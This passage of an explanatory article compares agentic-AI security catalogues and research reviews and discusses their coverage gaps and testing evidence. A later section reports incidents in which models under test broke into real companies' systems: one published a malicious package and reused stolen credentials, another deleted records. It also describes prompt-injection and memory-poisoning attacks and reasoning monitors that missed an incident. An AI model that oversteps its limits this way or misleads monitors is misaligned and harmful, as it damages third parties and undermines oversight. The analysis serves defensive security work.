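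OWASP's 65.3% score is for a suite of five documents, including its controls and its work with MAESTRO, so either of its two lists might score lower alone. The sixteen frameworks do not include Microsoft's taxonomy.

The second column, which measures coverage more strictly, is more useful to an engineer than the first. Nguyen and colleagues write that the Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework provides no specific technical controls. It still covers 79 of the 193 items under their definition, which counts general duties such as monitoring a system as indirect coverage. By the stricter measure, OWASP leads with 28 items and ATLAS is second.

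Non-determinism was the worst-covered category, with an average score of 1.23 across the frameworks. An agent with this problem can act differently when given the same request twice, so a safeguard that works in a test may fail the next day. Data leakage averaged 1.34 and exploitation of trust between agents 1.37. Memory poisoning was covered best, at 1.58, which is consistent with how closely the four catalogues matched on the stored invoice note.

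The study's abstract also states that no framework covers a majority of any category. This cannot be right, because a framework that covers 65.3% of the whole list must cover more than half of at least one category. OWASP's average score of 2.12 for memory poisoning also contradicts the claim, since the average could not exceed 2 if most items scored 1. Nguyen and colleagues may have meant what they write beside one of their charts, that no category has good coverage from a majority of the frameworks.

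The percentages also depend on how finely the list divides each subject. Non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation have 34 items each, while injection has seven. Perfect advice on injection would therefore add at most 3.6 percentage points to a framework's result.

Five of the items had no coverage in any framework. Three concern two particular planning algorithms and matter only to firms whose agents use them, and a fourth is a catch-all for "other" risks of trust between agents. The broader weaknesses deserve more attention, so a team that relies on these frameworks should repeat its tests to see how much the agent's behaviour varies and trace where confidential data can leave the system.

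### Which threats researchers have tested

A catalogue can include a threat that nobody has tried against an agent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) separates threats documented in the literature from those demonstrated in experiments. The review draws on 66 studies and groups the threats into 32 families.

It gives each threat several labels instead of a single class. The labels show which parts of the agent the threat affects, which boundary it crosses, which security property it violates and which kinds of agent system researchers have tested. In one example, which closely resembles the false supplier, a malicious document alters an agent's reasoning, persists in memory and eventually triggers an unauthorised action. The labels can show that an attack involves all three stages but not their order, so an investigator would still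 need a sequence like those in ATLAS.

Baek and colleagues selected 22 experimental studies that attacked agents and released code, prompts, data or test scripts. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups. Only seven tested a defence. The experiments concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. They provide less evidence on human approval, governance failures and attacks that persist across sessions.

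The review acknowledges that these counts describe a selected group of studies. It required public material, which excludes evidence such as Microsoft's year of attacks on deployed agents. The seven studies with a defence also vary in quality, because testing a defence once is easier than testing it against an attacker who adapts to it.

Even similar experiments can measure different things. AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email and banking, checks whether the agent completes the attacker's task. In another study, the attacker intercepts messages between agents and succeeds if the agents change their answers to multiple-choice questions as the attacker specified. A table of attack success rates could list both results, although only AgentDojo tests whether an agent takes a harmful action.

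Baek and colleagues recommend separating three levels of success. In the expense example, these would be a model response that treats the false supplier as approved, a change in the agent's memory or plan, and the payment itself. An experiment that stops at the first level does not show that a firm would lose money, because the payment system might still reject an unknown account.

The order in which agents communicate also affects the results. Chains of agents were particularly vulnerable in the study of intercepted messages, but were generally among the safer arrangements in a study of private data leaking between agents. A catalogue therefore can't give chains a single risk rating, because the risk depends on what the attacker controls and wants.

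Evidence on defences is thin in the larger review as well. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 in which anyone had tested it against that attack. They judged the protection strong in 32 of these, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

Recovery is an even larger gap in the research. Of the 452 safeguards recorded, 247 aim to prevent an attack and 141 to detect one. Fourteen repair what the attack changed, for example by cleaning the agent's memory, and two support the wider response to an incident. To recover after the €6,000 payment, the firm would have to find the false note, check which other payments relied on it and remove any copies the agent had passed on.

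### Harm without an attacker

T7, ASI10 and the safety half of Microsoft's taxonomy partly cover agents that misbehave without anyone attacking them, such as the Replit agent that deleted a live database. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed a harder case, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems on their own.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. All occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. No prompt specified which systems were part of the exercise, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

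| Model | What it did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | It disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
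| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated third parties' accounts | It stopped after concluding that the systems were real, but continued in most reruns |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Only a preliminary assessment so far |

These incidents fit T7 well, as it covers harmful or forbidden actions in pursuit of a goal. Anthropic identified two recurring faults: biased reasoning, in which the models dismissed or misinterpreted signs that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

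The deceptive part of T7 fits less well because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. It did find weak evidence in Mythos 5's internal activity that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state.

ASI10 covers an agent that acts harmfully outside its intended role while still looking legitimate. The testers did not intend the exercise to include the real companies, but the models broke into those companies' systems while trying to solve it, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any other goal. Whether the models left their role depends on whether that role included unwritten limits. It is reasonable to think it did, since a professional hired to attack a test system would know not to publish malware for strangers to install.

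Neither entry covers the misconfigured connection. Microsoft's entry on insufficient isolation comes closer, so fully describing these incidents would require one code for the agent's behaviour and another for the environment.

There are good reasons to keep such events out of a catalogue of attacks. No adversary was involved, and ATLAS already leaves out accidents. Counting accidents with attacks would also make it harder to tell how often criminals target agents. The two academic reviews set similar limits. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors, and Baek and colleagues include misalignment only if somebody induces it, implants it or could exploit it.

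The cause of an incident can also be hard to establish. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September the company had concluded that the models were misaligned and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. Catalogue maintainers usually have no access to the full records, so they would find it even harder to decide whether an incident belonged under T7.

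The company whose database Mythos 5 entered did, however, suffer an attack. It faced a malicious package, leaked credentials and unauthorised access, and needed the same defences as it would against a human intruder. The company running the agent can also use some of the same controls whether or not an outsider has hijacked the agent. Anthropic believes these incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, which would also stop a hijacked agent.

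Isolation does not solve the whole problem, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. An attacker might also exploit biased reasoning by telling an agent that a real target is a simulation, and the fault could then qualify even under Baek and colleagues' narrower rule.

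A list that covers only attackers can also leave a gap in testing. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. That situation can arise without an attack, so a tester working only from a list of possible attackers would have little reason to try it.

Catalogues that teams use before deployment have a stronger case for including failures that no attacker caused, provided that each record states whether anyone attacked the agent. Microsoft partly does this by separating security from safety. OWASP's T7 and ASI10 do not, because each combines agents that an attacker has influenced with agents that went wrong without one. OWASP could split both entries. ATLAS has less reason to add such failures, since people use it mainly to reproduce and detect what adversaries do.

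Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A firm that follows OWASP's advice to have a second model check an agent's plan should also test that model on an agent that nobody has attacked, because such an agent may give convincing but mistaken reasons for a harmful step.
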